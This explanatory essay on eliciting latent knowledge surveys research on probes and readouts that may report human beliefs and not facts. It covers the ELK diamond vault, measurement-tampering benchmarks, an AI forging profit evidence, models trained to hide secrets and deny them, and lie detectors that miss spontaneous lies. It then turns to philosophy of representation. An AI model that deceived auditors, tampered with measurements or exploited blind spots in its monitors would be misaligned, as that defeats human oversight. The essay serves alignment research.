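In the Kraków tests, the experimenters knew the right answer to every question. Someone auditing an AI system often doesn't, because the audit is meant to uncover things that people can't check for themselves. The auditor might train a readout, which is a probe or an extra output that answers questions from the network's activations. People have to supply the training answers, so the readout may learn to report either the facts or what people would conclude.

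### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary vault whose AI system operates locks and other machinery to protect a diamond. A network predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The network probably has to represent the swap somewhere in its activations to predict the video correctly, even though nobody could see the swap on camera.

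The owner therefore adds a readout and trains it on questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using situations simple enough for people to judge. Let A(x) be the true answer in situation x, and B(x) the answer a person would give after seeing the video and the list of actions. If people label every training example correctly, then

A(x) = B(x) for every training input x.

Christiano and colleagues call a readout a direct translator if it converts the network's own state into a statement of the facts, and a human simulator if it works out what a human observer would believe. Both have the same training error.

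A separating input is a situation that people misjudge. People also supply the label, so the label is their mistaken belief, B(x), and training would penalise the readout that gave the true answer. Even a few mistaken labels in the vault's training data would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. In Othello, the experimenter could avoid this problem by calculating the board after any list of moves.

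### Attempts to get better labels

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work in every case they can think of, however unlikely. In one of their proposals, one person operates the machinery and tries to fool a second person who is watching through a camera. The operator then supplies the labels. Suppose the operator exploits a weakness in the camera that the observer doesn't think of. The operator's label is right and the observer's answer is wrong, so this input separates the facts from the observer's belief.

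However, a readout could match the operator's labels by simulating a more careful observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. Such a readout would still miss a swap that relied on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but explaining everything the network has learned might take far more computation than training it. In that case, a readout could follow the best conclusion people could reach with their help.

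Another approach is to choose between readouts by a criterion other than their fit to the labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding readouts whose answers vary more with the network's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the actions and the video. But a readout's answers could vary with the internal state without following the facts, if the readout used that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would think consistent with the video.

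These counterexamples show that training could produce the wrong readout, but not that it usually does. The network already computes much of what a direct translator needs, so a direct translator might be easier to learn. To find out which readout training produces, researchers have to build situations where they know A(x) but don't use it to train the readout.

### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a synthetic world made of short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, and a "protector" and a "robber" then run commands that may remove it. Three measurements check the brightest object in the list, the hardest object and the printed contents. In one program, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has already altered the code for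 the other two measurements, so all three still indicate a diamond.

The measurements take the place of the observer here. The 5,000 trusted training programs use only simple commands, and their measurements are always right. Another 20,000 programs use more complicated commands. In 40 per cent of these, the diamond is present and all three measurements indicate that it is. In 10 per cent, the diamond is gone but all three measurements still indicate that it is present. The experimenters never give the readout the true answers for these 20,000 programs, but use those answers to score it.

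The score is the AUROC, which here is the probability that the readout ranks a randomly chosen program with a real diamond above a randomly chosen program with faked measurements. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. For one of these, Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, which suggests that someone had tampered with only some of them. They then used the probe to look for successful tampering. This method depends on failed attempts leaving evidence.

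The other three datasets were harder. One consists of stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit and may forge the evidence instead. The language model GPT-4 judged what really happened in each story. A probe trained with these judgements was almost perfect, so the activations contained the information needed to tell real profits from forged ones. But probes trained only on the trusted stories scored clearly below 0.5, so they tended to rank forged profits above real ones. On a dataset of programs that might pass their tests despite being wrong, no method improved much on the baselines.

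### Questions for Alice and Bob

Instead of the truth, a readout may follow measurements or the network's own output. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". In one set, the question was whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. With Bob in the prompt, the model learned to answer yes for any city east of Greenwich, so it would put Sydney in the north.

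The probes were trained on Alice's questions, where the model's output matches the true answer, and tested on Bob's, where it often doesn't. The best kind of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between following Bob's answers and following the truth. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75 per cent.

Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. An auditor who doesn't know the answers to Bob's questions can't pick the layer that scores best on them, so Mallen and colleagues took the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on familiar questions.

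This is good evidence that a probe can follow the truth when the model's output doesn't. It is weaker evidence against a human simulator, because people can answer most of these questions correctly. A probe that followed an informed person's beliefs would have done just as well.

Applying such results to a real system assumes that its activations also contain the fact in a form the readout can use, and that moving from cases people can check to cases they can't is similar to the shift in the experiment. The first assumption may fail if training changes the network much more than the light fine-tuning for Bob did. Even ordinary changes of format can matter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

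### What else changes when a statement is true

Probes for truth in language models have a similar problem, because several other properties vary with truth in ordinary training examples. A probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" might respond to the association between Paris and France rather than to truth. Negated sentences can test for this, because such a probe would also rate "Paris is not in France" as true.

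In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from the fourth layer on were almost perfect on plain factual sentences. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. Probes also carry over to negated sentences better in larger models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), they did so on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B but on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

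von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from three other candidates. In the likelihood test, examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made the model more likely to give one. In the persona test, the prompt gave the model a character with a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13. In the compliance test, the prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offer "(13)" and "[11]", so that only the wrong answer followed the instruction.

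They also had models play characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and put both true and false answers after each character's prompt. The table shows the AUROC of five earlier kinds of probe and their new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Characters | Likelihood | Private belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
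| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five earlier probes scored below chance on compliance. The score of 0.032 means the probe ranked the wrong answer in the right format above the correct answer in about 97 per cent of pairs.

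Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on additional examples in which the prompt demanded a false answer, but still labelled each answer by its truth. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on characters is more informative, because the probe's training data contained no such characters. But passing the three tests doesn't guarantee success on characters. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 on characters.

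The new probe might still follow human beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in its usual role, and one of the researchers checked the answers by hand. The truth, the model's usual answer and an informed person's belief were therefore the same for every question about the characters.

### When the user is wrong

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, came closer to testing for an observer's beliefs. They asked a model science questions, then asked again with an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted the model as lying when it dropped its original answer for the user's. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were nearly perfect on statements of the same kind, but scored only about 0.55 on these lies.

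If the probes had followed the user's belief, their ranking would have been reversed rather than close to chance. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lies together, it did well on all of them, so training on one kind had failed to find a direction that they share. The near-chance result therefore doesn't mean that the model has no common representation of truth, although *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) draws roughly that conclusion from probes that have little in common and fail to carry over between tasks.

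But the model may not use that direction. In a smaller model, Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations and measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the shared direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects are small, but they suggest that a direction can be useful to an auditor even if the model does not exploit its correspondence with the truth.

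### Lies learned in training

Most of these tests use a prompt to make the model lie. An auditor would be more worried about a model that had learned during training to hide something. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. The method that worked best at revealing the secrets was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model complete it, which doesn't require reading the model's activations.

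Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have hidden habits or beliefs for the UK's AI Security Institute. One set of models assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, these models use feminine forms, but they deny having any information about the user's gender. The table compares three detectors on prompted lies and on the trained models' lies. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

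| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold above which a detector's score counts as a lie. The first probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still usually scored lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated them.

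A fourth detector, a language model that read the trained models' written reasoning, scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues caution that the comparison favours this detector. To show that a model was lying, they had to show that it believed something else, and they did this mainly by reading its reasoning. The test is also partly circular, because anyone who can verify a hidden belief already has a lie detector that works in at least some situations. They reduced the problem by testing whether the belief affected new tasks, much as other researchers do with implanted facts.

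An average score can also hide a failure on the lies that matter most. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama 3.3 70B. Of the 2,928 deceptive answers in the test, only 122 were spontaneous, and the detector barely distinguished these from honest ones. A detector that was perfect on the prompted lies and no better than chance on the spontaneous ones would score

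(2,806 × 1 + 122 × 0.5) / 2,928 ≈ 0.98.

A probe could therefore achieve the headline score having learned almost nothing about spontaneous lies. Similarly, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on identical answers that followed either honest or deceptive instructions. Most scored above 0.95 on another dataset of this kind, but none exceeded 0.706 on role-play, where the deception was in the answer itself.

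### What would have happened otherwise

In the vault example, there is a fact about the diamond even if nobody can see it. Auditors of control systems also ask about events that never happened, such as whether another action would have prevented an accident. They may want to answer with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys such simulators in fields including robotics and autonomous driving, and lists safe deployment in safety-critical settings as a goal for future work.

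*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that records of what happened are not enough to answer such questions, however many records there are and however good the simulator is. Each record contains the result of only one action under one set of hidden conditions, so it doesn't show what a different action would have done under the same conditions.

The proof uses two mechanisms that one can picture as simulators of a boat in a hidden current. The current's strength, U, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both simulators predict that a boat heading north drifts by U. For a boat heading east, the first predicts a drift of U and the second a drift of 1 − U.

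| Current U | Drift heading north, both simulators | Drift heading east, first simulator | Drift heading east, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose a boat hits a reef if it drifts more than 0.8. Both simulators give the same distribution of drifts for each heading, with a 20 per cent chance of hitting the reef on either one. But suppose a boat heading north drifts 0.9 and hits the reef. If it had headed east instead, it would have drifted 0.9 again in the first simulator, but only 0.1 in the second, where it would have missed the reef.

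The general theorem covers simulators that draw a random number for the hidden conditions and convert it into an outcome. The random numbers can be relabeled separately for each action without changing how often any outcome occurs. This changes which outcomes occur under the same hidden conditions, so it changes the answer about the accident.

A separating input would have to repeat the hidden conditions, for example by sending two identical boats into the same current on different headings. Where this is impossible, an assumption about the physics can sometimes replace it. If the action and the disturbance simply add up, the outcome y of action a and the simulator's average predictions μ give the outcome of another action a′:

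y(a′) = y + μ(a′) − μ(a).

Both average drifts are 0.5 in the example, so the formula gives 0.9 for the boat heading east. This value is right if the first simulator is correct. If the second is correct, the value is badly wrong, and the formula's mean squared error is four times that of always guessing 0.5.

The paper shows that the formula is a good approximation over short times when the action and the disturbance act as separate smooth forces. The squared error, relative to the variation that the disturbance causes, is at most proportional to the square of the duration, so halving the duration cuts this limit to a quarter. In four simulated environments, predictions made with the formula explained 86–96 per cent of the variation in the true alternative outcomes, up from 38–46 per cent without it. The formula can fail when objects collide, or when a worn motor delivers only part of the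 commanded force.

### How much three answers are worth

When separating inputs do exist, an auditor can calculate how strongly the results favour one candidate. Suppose an experimenter builds test vaults in which the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, and asks the readout whether someone has taken it. A readout that follows the facts answers "yes" on 90 per cent of such items. One that follows an observer's beliefs answers "yes" on 10 per cent, because observers occasionally notice the swap. After three independent "yes" results, the ratio of the probabilities is

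0.9³ / 0.1³ = 0.729 / 0.001 = 729.

The results therefore favour the first candidate, the facts, by 729 to 1. If the auditor had first thought the second candidate 99 times as likely, the odds would now be 729 to 99, or about 7 to 1. A fourth test with the answer "no" would divide the 729 by nine.

Three different kinds of swap give much stronger evidence than three versions of one, because their results are more likely to be independent. Suppose there is an even chance that all three items use the same trick and must give the same result. The probability of three "yes" results is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.8145 for the first candidate and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505 for the second. The ratio falls from 729 to about 16.

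The calculation also compares only the listed candidates. A readout that output "yes" whenever a plan contained unusual commands might also output "yes" on 90 per cent of these items, and the results would not count against it.

### When the difference affects safety

Arguably, the distinction doesn't matter if two readouts give the same answers in every situation where anyone uses them. Cooney and colleagues describe a similar "weak hope" for lie detectors, that a detector can help an audit even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. A probe that follows compliance can catch many lies if lying usually breaks the model's instructions.

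They contrast this with a "strong hope" that detectors could justify, for example, 95 per cent confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Their results show that current methods fall far short of this. They think even a perfect readout of beliefs could miss a harmful goal, because a model could have one without being aware enough of it to report it.

The distinction matters when conditions change. If someone instructs the model to lie, the probe that follows compliance may rate the lie as more truthful than the true answer, as it did with the answers in brackets. Similarly, the two boat simulators agree on the risk of each heading before a trip, so a captain choosing a heading can use either. They disagree only when an investigator asks what would have happened on another heading in that same current.

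A system that chooses its own actions can bring about the change itself. Suppose people misjudge one plan in 10,000. If the vault's owner picks plans at random, a readout that follows people's beliefs will be wrong about one plan in 10,000 for this reason. But if the system compares 50,000 independently generated plans, the chance that at least one would fool people is

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.993.

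The system then carries out the plan with the best-looking video, and a perfect fake may look as good as the real diamond or better. A readout gives a reason to reject a plan that produces such a fake only if it follows the facts rather than people's beliefs. The error rate measured on randomly chosen plans can therefore be far too low an estimate, so an auditor should measure it on the plans that the system's search ranks highest.

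## When a separating input leaves the target undecided

Suppose the vault's system replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, and the readout indicates that the diamond is still there. The auditor arranged the swap, so this is a separating input, but the result is ambiguous. The readout may follow an observer's beliefs and be right about them, or it may follow the facts and be wrong. Philosophers have debated the same ambiguity in a frog's perception for decades.

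### A mistake or a different target

In the simplified version philosophers discuss, a cell in a frog's visual system becomes active when something small and dark moves past, and triggers a tongue strike at that spot. The frog catches flies this way, but it also snaps at a dark pellet moving on the end of a wire. If nearly every small, dark, moving thing in its pond is a fly, the pellet separates two things the cell's activity could indicate that normally coincide. The activity might wrongly indicate a fly, or correctly indicate something small, dark and moving.

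One can't count everything that triggers a state as part of what it is about, because a frog's state that both flies and pellets trigger would then be about flies or pellets, and the frog could never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Looking for the strongest correlation makes the problem worse, because the probability that a fly or a pellet is present, given the state, is at least as high as the probability that a fly is.

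Ruth Millikan's answer starts from the mechanism that uses the state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains it, the tongue-striking mechanism exists because it fed the frog's ancestors. It fed them when the state occurred with food, so the state is about frog food. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore mistaken.

Karen Neander starts instead from the mechanism that produces the state. Natural selection can favour a response only to features that affect the visual system, and nutritional value doesn't affect it. The state is therefore about something small, dark and moving, and the pellet fits that description. Frogs can still be wrong on this account, as when some frogs with brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark enough to be a proper trigger.

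In Fodor's own solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a state is about dogs if dogs trigger it and everything else that triggers it does so only because dogs do. Dogs, however, would trigger it even if the other things didn't. A fox in poor light triggers the thought of a dog only because dogs trigger it, so the thought is about dogs, and having it in response to the fox is an error.

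We can apply this to the frog by imagining one link broken at a time. If all flies turned white, the frog would ignore them but still snap at dark pellets. If it lost its response to small, dark, moving things, it would ignore both. This favours Neander's candidate. Fodor requires the dependence to hold at a single moment, so one can't object that frogs snap at pellets only because their ancestors gained from snapping at flies.

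Shea, whose account of exploited correspondences the first section described, asks which condition best explains how the frog catches its prey. Shea's answer is roughly that a fly is there, even though the frog can't tell flies from pellets. Shea objects that Neander's candidate leaves the frog's failures unexplained, because on that candidate a frog surrounded by inedible dark specks would starve while all its internal states were accurate. Neander replies that vision scientists want to know how the frog picks out prey at all, and they explain that by the visible features it detects.

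| Account | What the frog's state is about | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Fodor, applied as above | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Shea | Roughly, a fly | Yes |

On all four accounts, the frog will snap at the pellet. The pellet therefore shows what triggers the state, and the dispute is over the standard for judging the response. Shea gives another example in which the trigger differs from the standard. A rainforest frog finds pools for its eggs by the sight and smell of pitcher plants, which hold almost all the pools in its habitat. A pool elsewhere would serve just as well, so spawning there would not be a failure, and Shea concludes that the frog's state is about water.

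With a network, an experimenter can often learn more by adding a new source of evidence. Suppose the vault's network also receives the reading of a scale under the diamond, which no human observer ever sees, and the fake is slightly too light. A readout that follows the facts, and missed the swap only because the earlier evidence was misleading, should now report it, while one that follows the observer's beliefs should not. If the report stays the same, the experimenter still has to check that the network has registered the scale's reading and learned that a low weight indicates a swap.

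Some simple systems don't allow this test because they have only one source of evidence. Fred Dretske's example was an ocean bacterium that is poisoned by oxygen. Tiny internal magnets pull it towards magnetic north, which in its habitat leads down to oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet can lead it up into oxygen-rich water, where it dies. The magnet separates the direction of the field from the direction of the mud, but Dretske thought this left open whether the bacterium had misjudged where the mud was or correctly followed the field. He proposed that a state is clearly about something distant only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it. With a fixed set of cues, the state could always be about one cue or another.

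### Candidates that never come apart

No input can separate recodings, such as the "mine" and "yours" description of an Othello board and the black and white one. A law of nature can make two candidates almost as hard to separate. A body's gravitational mass determines how hard gravity pulls on it, and its inertial mass determines how strongly it resists a push. Physicists have always found the two to be proportional, so a network that stores one number for mass could be following either. An experimenter could break this law in a simulation by giving a body a gravitational mass of two kilograms and an inertial mass of one. If the network inferred the mass from the body's weight, it would predict half the true acceleration from a push, and if it inferred the mass from a push, it would predict half the true weight. Neither error would show which kind of mass the network follows, because it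 uses the same number for both.

Fodor's test fails here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called jade. Anything that stopped jadeite from triggering the thought of jade would also have stopped nephrite. Each mineral's link to the thought depends on the other's, so the thought is about neither mineral in particular.

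One might then choose the candidate that a simple probe can read, which in Othello favours "mine" and "yours". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) show in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* why there must be some limit on how one may translate activations into candidates. They count a network as implementing an algorithm if one can translate its states into the algorithm's variables so that changes to either have matching effects. They report a 2025 proof by Sutter and others that, with no limit on the translation and under mild assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

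Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task from psychology. A child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether both pairs have the same relation (matching or different). One circuit stores whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, then compares the two results. Another stores whether the shapes match but calculates the final answer directly from all four objects.

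| Shapes match | Faces match | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

The second circuit never stores whether the faces match. But the faces match exactly when the first and last columns agree, so one can always recover that value from the two the circuit does store. A linear probe can't do this, for the same reason that it can't recover the colour of an Othello disc from its owner and whose turn it is. Preferring simple readouts therefore leads to the sensible conclusion that only the first circuit represents the comparison of faces.

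Simplicity is still only a guide. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as the order of magnitude along that direction. The networks use this arrangement even though a linear readout misses it. Geiger and colleagues justify a preference for simple translations by arguing that an algorithm stated in terms close to the system's own workings is more likely to predict its behaviour on new inputs.

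Shea's appeal to explanation can separate some candidates that no input separates. Suppose every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's pond were a fly. Fodor argued that natural selection could not then favour responding to flies over responding to small, dark, moving things. Shea replies that the two are not interchangeable in a causal explanation, because the frog's ancestors survived because their prey was nutritious, not because it was dark.

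This reasoning gives no answer when two candidates explain success equally well. Shea accepts that the frog's state is indeterminate between representing a flying insect and a flying nutritious object, and that a rat's place cells may be indeterminate between absolute and relative distances. But the choices for different parts of a system depend on each other. In one of Shea's examples, a brain system judges whether a display of dots is mainly red. One part might register that most of the dots are red, or that red has the greatest density. Another part registers what will earn a reward, which can be read in the same two ways. Either reading explains the system's success if it applies to both parts, but a mixture of the two doesn't.

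If two candidates are recodings of each other and explain success equally well, as altitude in feet and altitude in metres do, there is probably no further fact about which one the model follows. This is only a small worry, because the remaining candidates agree about every input.

### More candidates than tests

Any finite set of tests also leaves candidates that differ only on untried inputs. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented colour. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".

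Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle about a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. An operation called "quus" gives x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both addition and quus. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant addition by "plus", so that the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5.

If a network can receive only 100 different inputs and answers each with yes or no, testing 90 of them leaves ten answers unknown, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions still fit the results. If the number of possible inputs is unlimited, infinitely many functions fit after any finite number of tests.

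For a network, though, an experimenter can look at more than past answers. A network that computes quus must contain something that reacts when a number reaches 57. Take the simplest possible adding network, which calculates

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

If the outputs for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0, 1 and 1, then b is 0 and both weights are 1. These three tests determine the formula's output for every pair of numbers, because the formula can't switch to a different rule at 57. Larger networks can switch rules. For example, the network that learned two versions of Othello had a small group of components that switched between the rules. But any such switch must be somewhere in the weights, where researchers can look for it.

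In Goodman's puzzle, which description looks simpler depends on one's vocabulary. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would define green as grue before the date and bleen after it, so to them green is the colour that switches. A network's structure offers a way to compare simplicity that avoids this problem, because the number of components the network needs to compute a function doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary.

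Knowing the mechanism doesn't completely answer Kripke's sceptic. Many networks run in half precision, a number format that can represent only even whole numbers just above 2,048. The simple network would add whole numbers correctly up to 2,048 and then give 2,048 + 1 as 2,048. We can see exactly where it departs from addition by inspecting the circuit. But engineers call the result a rounding error because they wanted addition, and we can't learn what they wanted from the circuit.

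Experimenters usually need to consider only candidates they have some reason to take seriously. In Othello, the parity of the move count is one such candidate because it is easy to compute from the input and matches the player's turn in most games. They can leave out a rule that follows the board in every tested game and its mirror image in all others, unless something in the network could distinguish the tested games from the rest. They can still miss a candidate, as with the readout that responds to unusual commands, so if an unexplained component affects the output, they have reason to add a candidate and run another test.

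### A new process for new inputs

A separating input, such as one with an edited fact, may also cause a network to do something it never does otherwise. Its response then doesn't show which structure it follows on ordinary inputs. Similarly, someone who walks to work by habit may take out a map when the usual street is closed. Watching them that day shows how well they read maps, but not how they find their way on other days.

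Experimenters can check for this by comparing the internal mechanisms on familiar and unfamiliar inputs:

1. On familiar inputs, find the activations that seem to hold the candidate's state. Copy them from one run into another and confirm that the output changes as the candidate predicts.
2. Fix their location and the rule for translating them into the candidate's state.
3. Repeat the copying between pairs of separating inputs, without adjusting either.
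4. Copy activations from familiar runs into separating ones, and the other way round.

If the output changes as predicted at every stage, the same mechanism probably handles both kinds of input. If the copying works only among familiar inputs, the separating inputs may have triggered a different process, so the result is weak evidence about how the network handles familiar inputs.

The second step matters because a flexible search can find a suitable-looking variable almost anywhere. Geiger and colleagues warn that a variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to locate it, and that this danger grows as search methods become more powerful. They also report an encouraging result by Huang and others (2025), who found that variables they had located with linear methods helped to predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task, including versions that other methods predicted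 poorly. In one such task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the changed versions state the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

The same reasoning applies to the child who compares shapes and faces. If the first circuit describes what the child does, replacing the faces with arrows that point up or down should make no difference once the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails with the arrows, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness represents at most sameness among faces.

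A wrong answer on an unfamiliar input doesn't always mean that a new process has taken over. Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand for the comparison task, and a network adapted from it makes the point. Let a be the difference between the two objects in the first pair and b the difference in the second, so that 0 means identical. The network calculates

y = max(0, | |a| − |b| | − 0.99 × (|a| + |b|))

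and answers that the pairs show the same relation if y is 0. Suppose that every difference in training was either 0 or 1.

| a | b | y | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Same relation | Same relation |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Different relations | Different relations |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Same relation | Same relation |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | Different relations | Same relation |

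In the last row, both pairs contain objects that differ, so the right answer is "same relation". The network uses the same arithmetic as in the other rows but gets this one wrong. We can describe it either as comparing the pairs correctly except when one difference is tiny, or as perfectly following an odd rule that treats a pair as identical if its difference is less than about 0.5 per cent of the other pair's.

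Geiger and colleagues discuss this choice for networks that match a simple algorithm nearly but not exactly. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exceptions will always match better. If we always chose the better match, every error would count as correct execution of the more complicated algorithm, and no network could misrepresent anything, which is the disjunction problem again. They conclude that misrepresentation seems to require sometimes preferring the less accurate description.

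They suggest two possible grounds for doing so. The simpler algorithm may predict new cases better, or the larger system may tend to correct the deviant answers as errors. An experimenter could test the small network for this tendency by training it further on graded differences. If the 0.99 rose to 0.999, the network would give wrong answers only for differences below about 0.05 per cent of the other pair's, and training would appear to be approaching the simple algorithm.

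Intermediate steps can also show where an error arises. The network's first layer still preserves the difference of 0.004, so its comparison of the second pair is correct, and the error comes from the later subtraction. Someone who saw only the final answer might conclude that the network had represented the second pair as identical.

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether an unfamiliar input triggers a new process. An auditor who wants to know what a system will do after a camera fails needs evidence of how it behaves with a failed camera, even if it works differently at other times. The possibility of a new process undermines only inferences from the unfamiliar case to the model the network normally uses.

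### Training history and current use

On Millikan's and Shea's accounts, what a state is about depends partly on the past. If so, a network's present responses can be evidence of what its states are about, but they can't be what makes it so.

Suppose two delivery companies in the harbour town from the first section each train a network to set fees for the three buildings. The first company charges one coin per kilometre from the harbour, and the second charges one coin per 100 metres of altitude. Both rules give fees of 1, 2 and 3 coins. If the networks start from the same random weights and train on the same descriptions of the buildings in the same order, they end up identical.

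Both companies now use their networks to find the fee for the fourth building, which is four kilometres away at an altitude of 200 metres, and both networks output 2 coins. The first company should have charged 4, so its network is wrong, while the second company's is right. No test of the networks could reveal this difference, because the networks are identical and only the origin of their training fees differs.

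The best-known objection to historical accounts is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that arises by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He talks and acts like the original, but he has no history of selection or learning, so on standard historical accounts his brain states are about nothing. Many people find this hard to believe. Millikan and Neander reply that intuition is a poor guide here, and that people before modern chemistry could likewise imagine water that was not H₂O.

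Shea limits the claim to simple systems and defends it with two machines that also arise by chance. One reliably catches moving objects. The other reliably reaches slightly to one side, so the objects glance off its hand. If success were whatever a machine reliably does, the second would succeed every time it failed to catch an object. A small change could also turn the first machine into the second, and on that view we couldn't say the change had made it worse. Once a machine has learned from even a little feedback, there is a standard it can fail to meet.

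Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives an account of representation that doesn't mention training history. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables reliable behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman holds that these conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary. On this view, separating inputs and internal interventions bear directly on whether a state represents something.

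Yetman also argues against tying representation to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map of Toronto. The definitions of structural representation that Artiga examines, however, require the correspondence to explain successful performance, so they need some standard of success. That standard need not be historical. Bence Nanay, for example, proposes that a trait's function is what would contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever the trait did in the past.

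Even if a network's history determines the target, we still have to say which part of that history counts. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that evolved for flight, but flying is no longer their function, so some philosophers consider only recent selection. The same choice arises for a chat model, because an internal state that helped it predict text may serve a different function after training on people's ratings. Considering only the most recent training could therefore give a different answer from considering all of it.

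A vault readout that repeats people's mistaken judgement is right by the training labels but wrong by the owner's intention. Shea allows both learning and a designer's intentions to establish functions, so a historical account doesn't automatically favour either standard.

A network's training history is easier to study than the history that shaped a frog's visual system, because a developer can keep the training examples, the source of each label and copies of the weights from different stages. The developer can use these records to find out why two candidates coincided and which of them produced the feedback. A separating input is still necessary, because the network may have learned something other than what the developer rewarded. The first delivery company's records show that it based the fees on distance, but the company has to test its network on the fourth building to discover that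 the network follows altitude.
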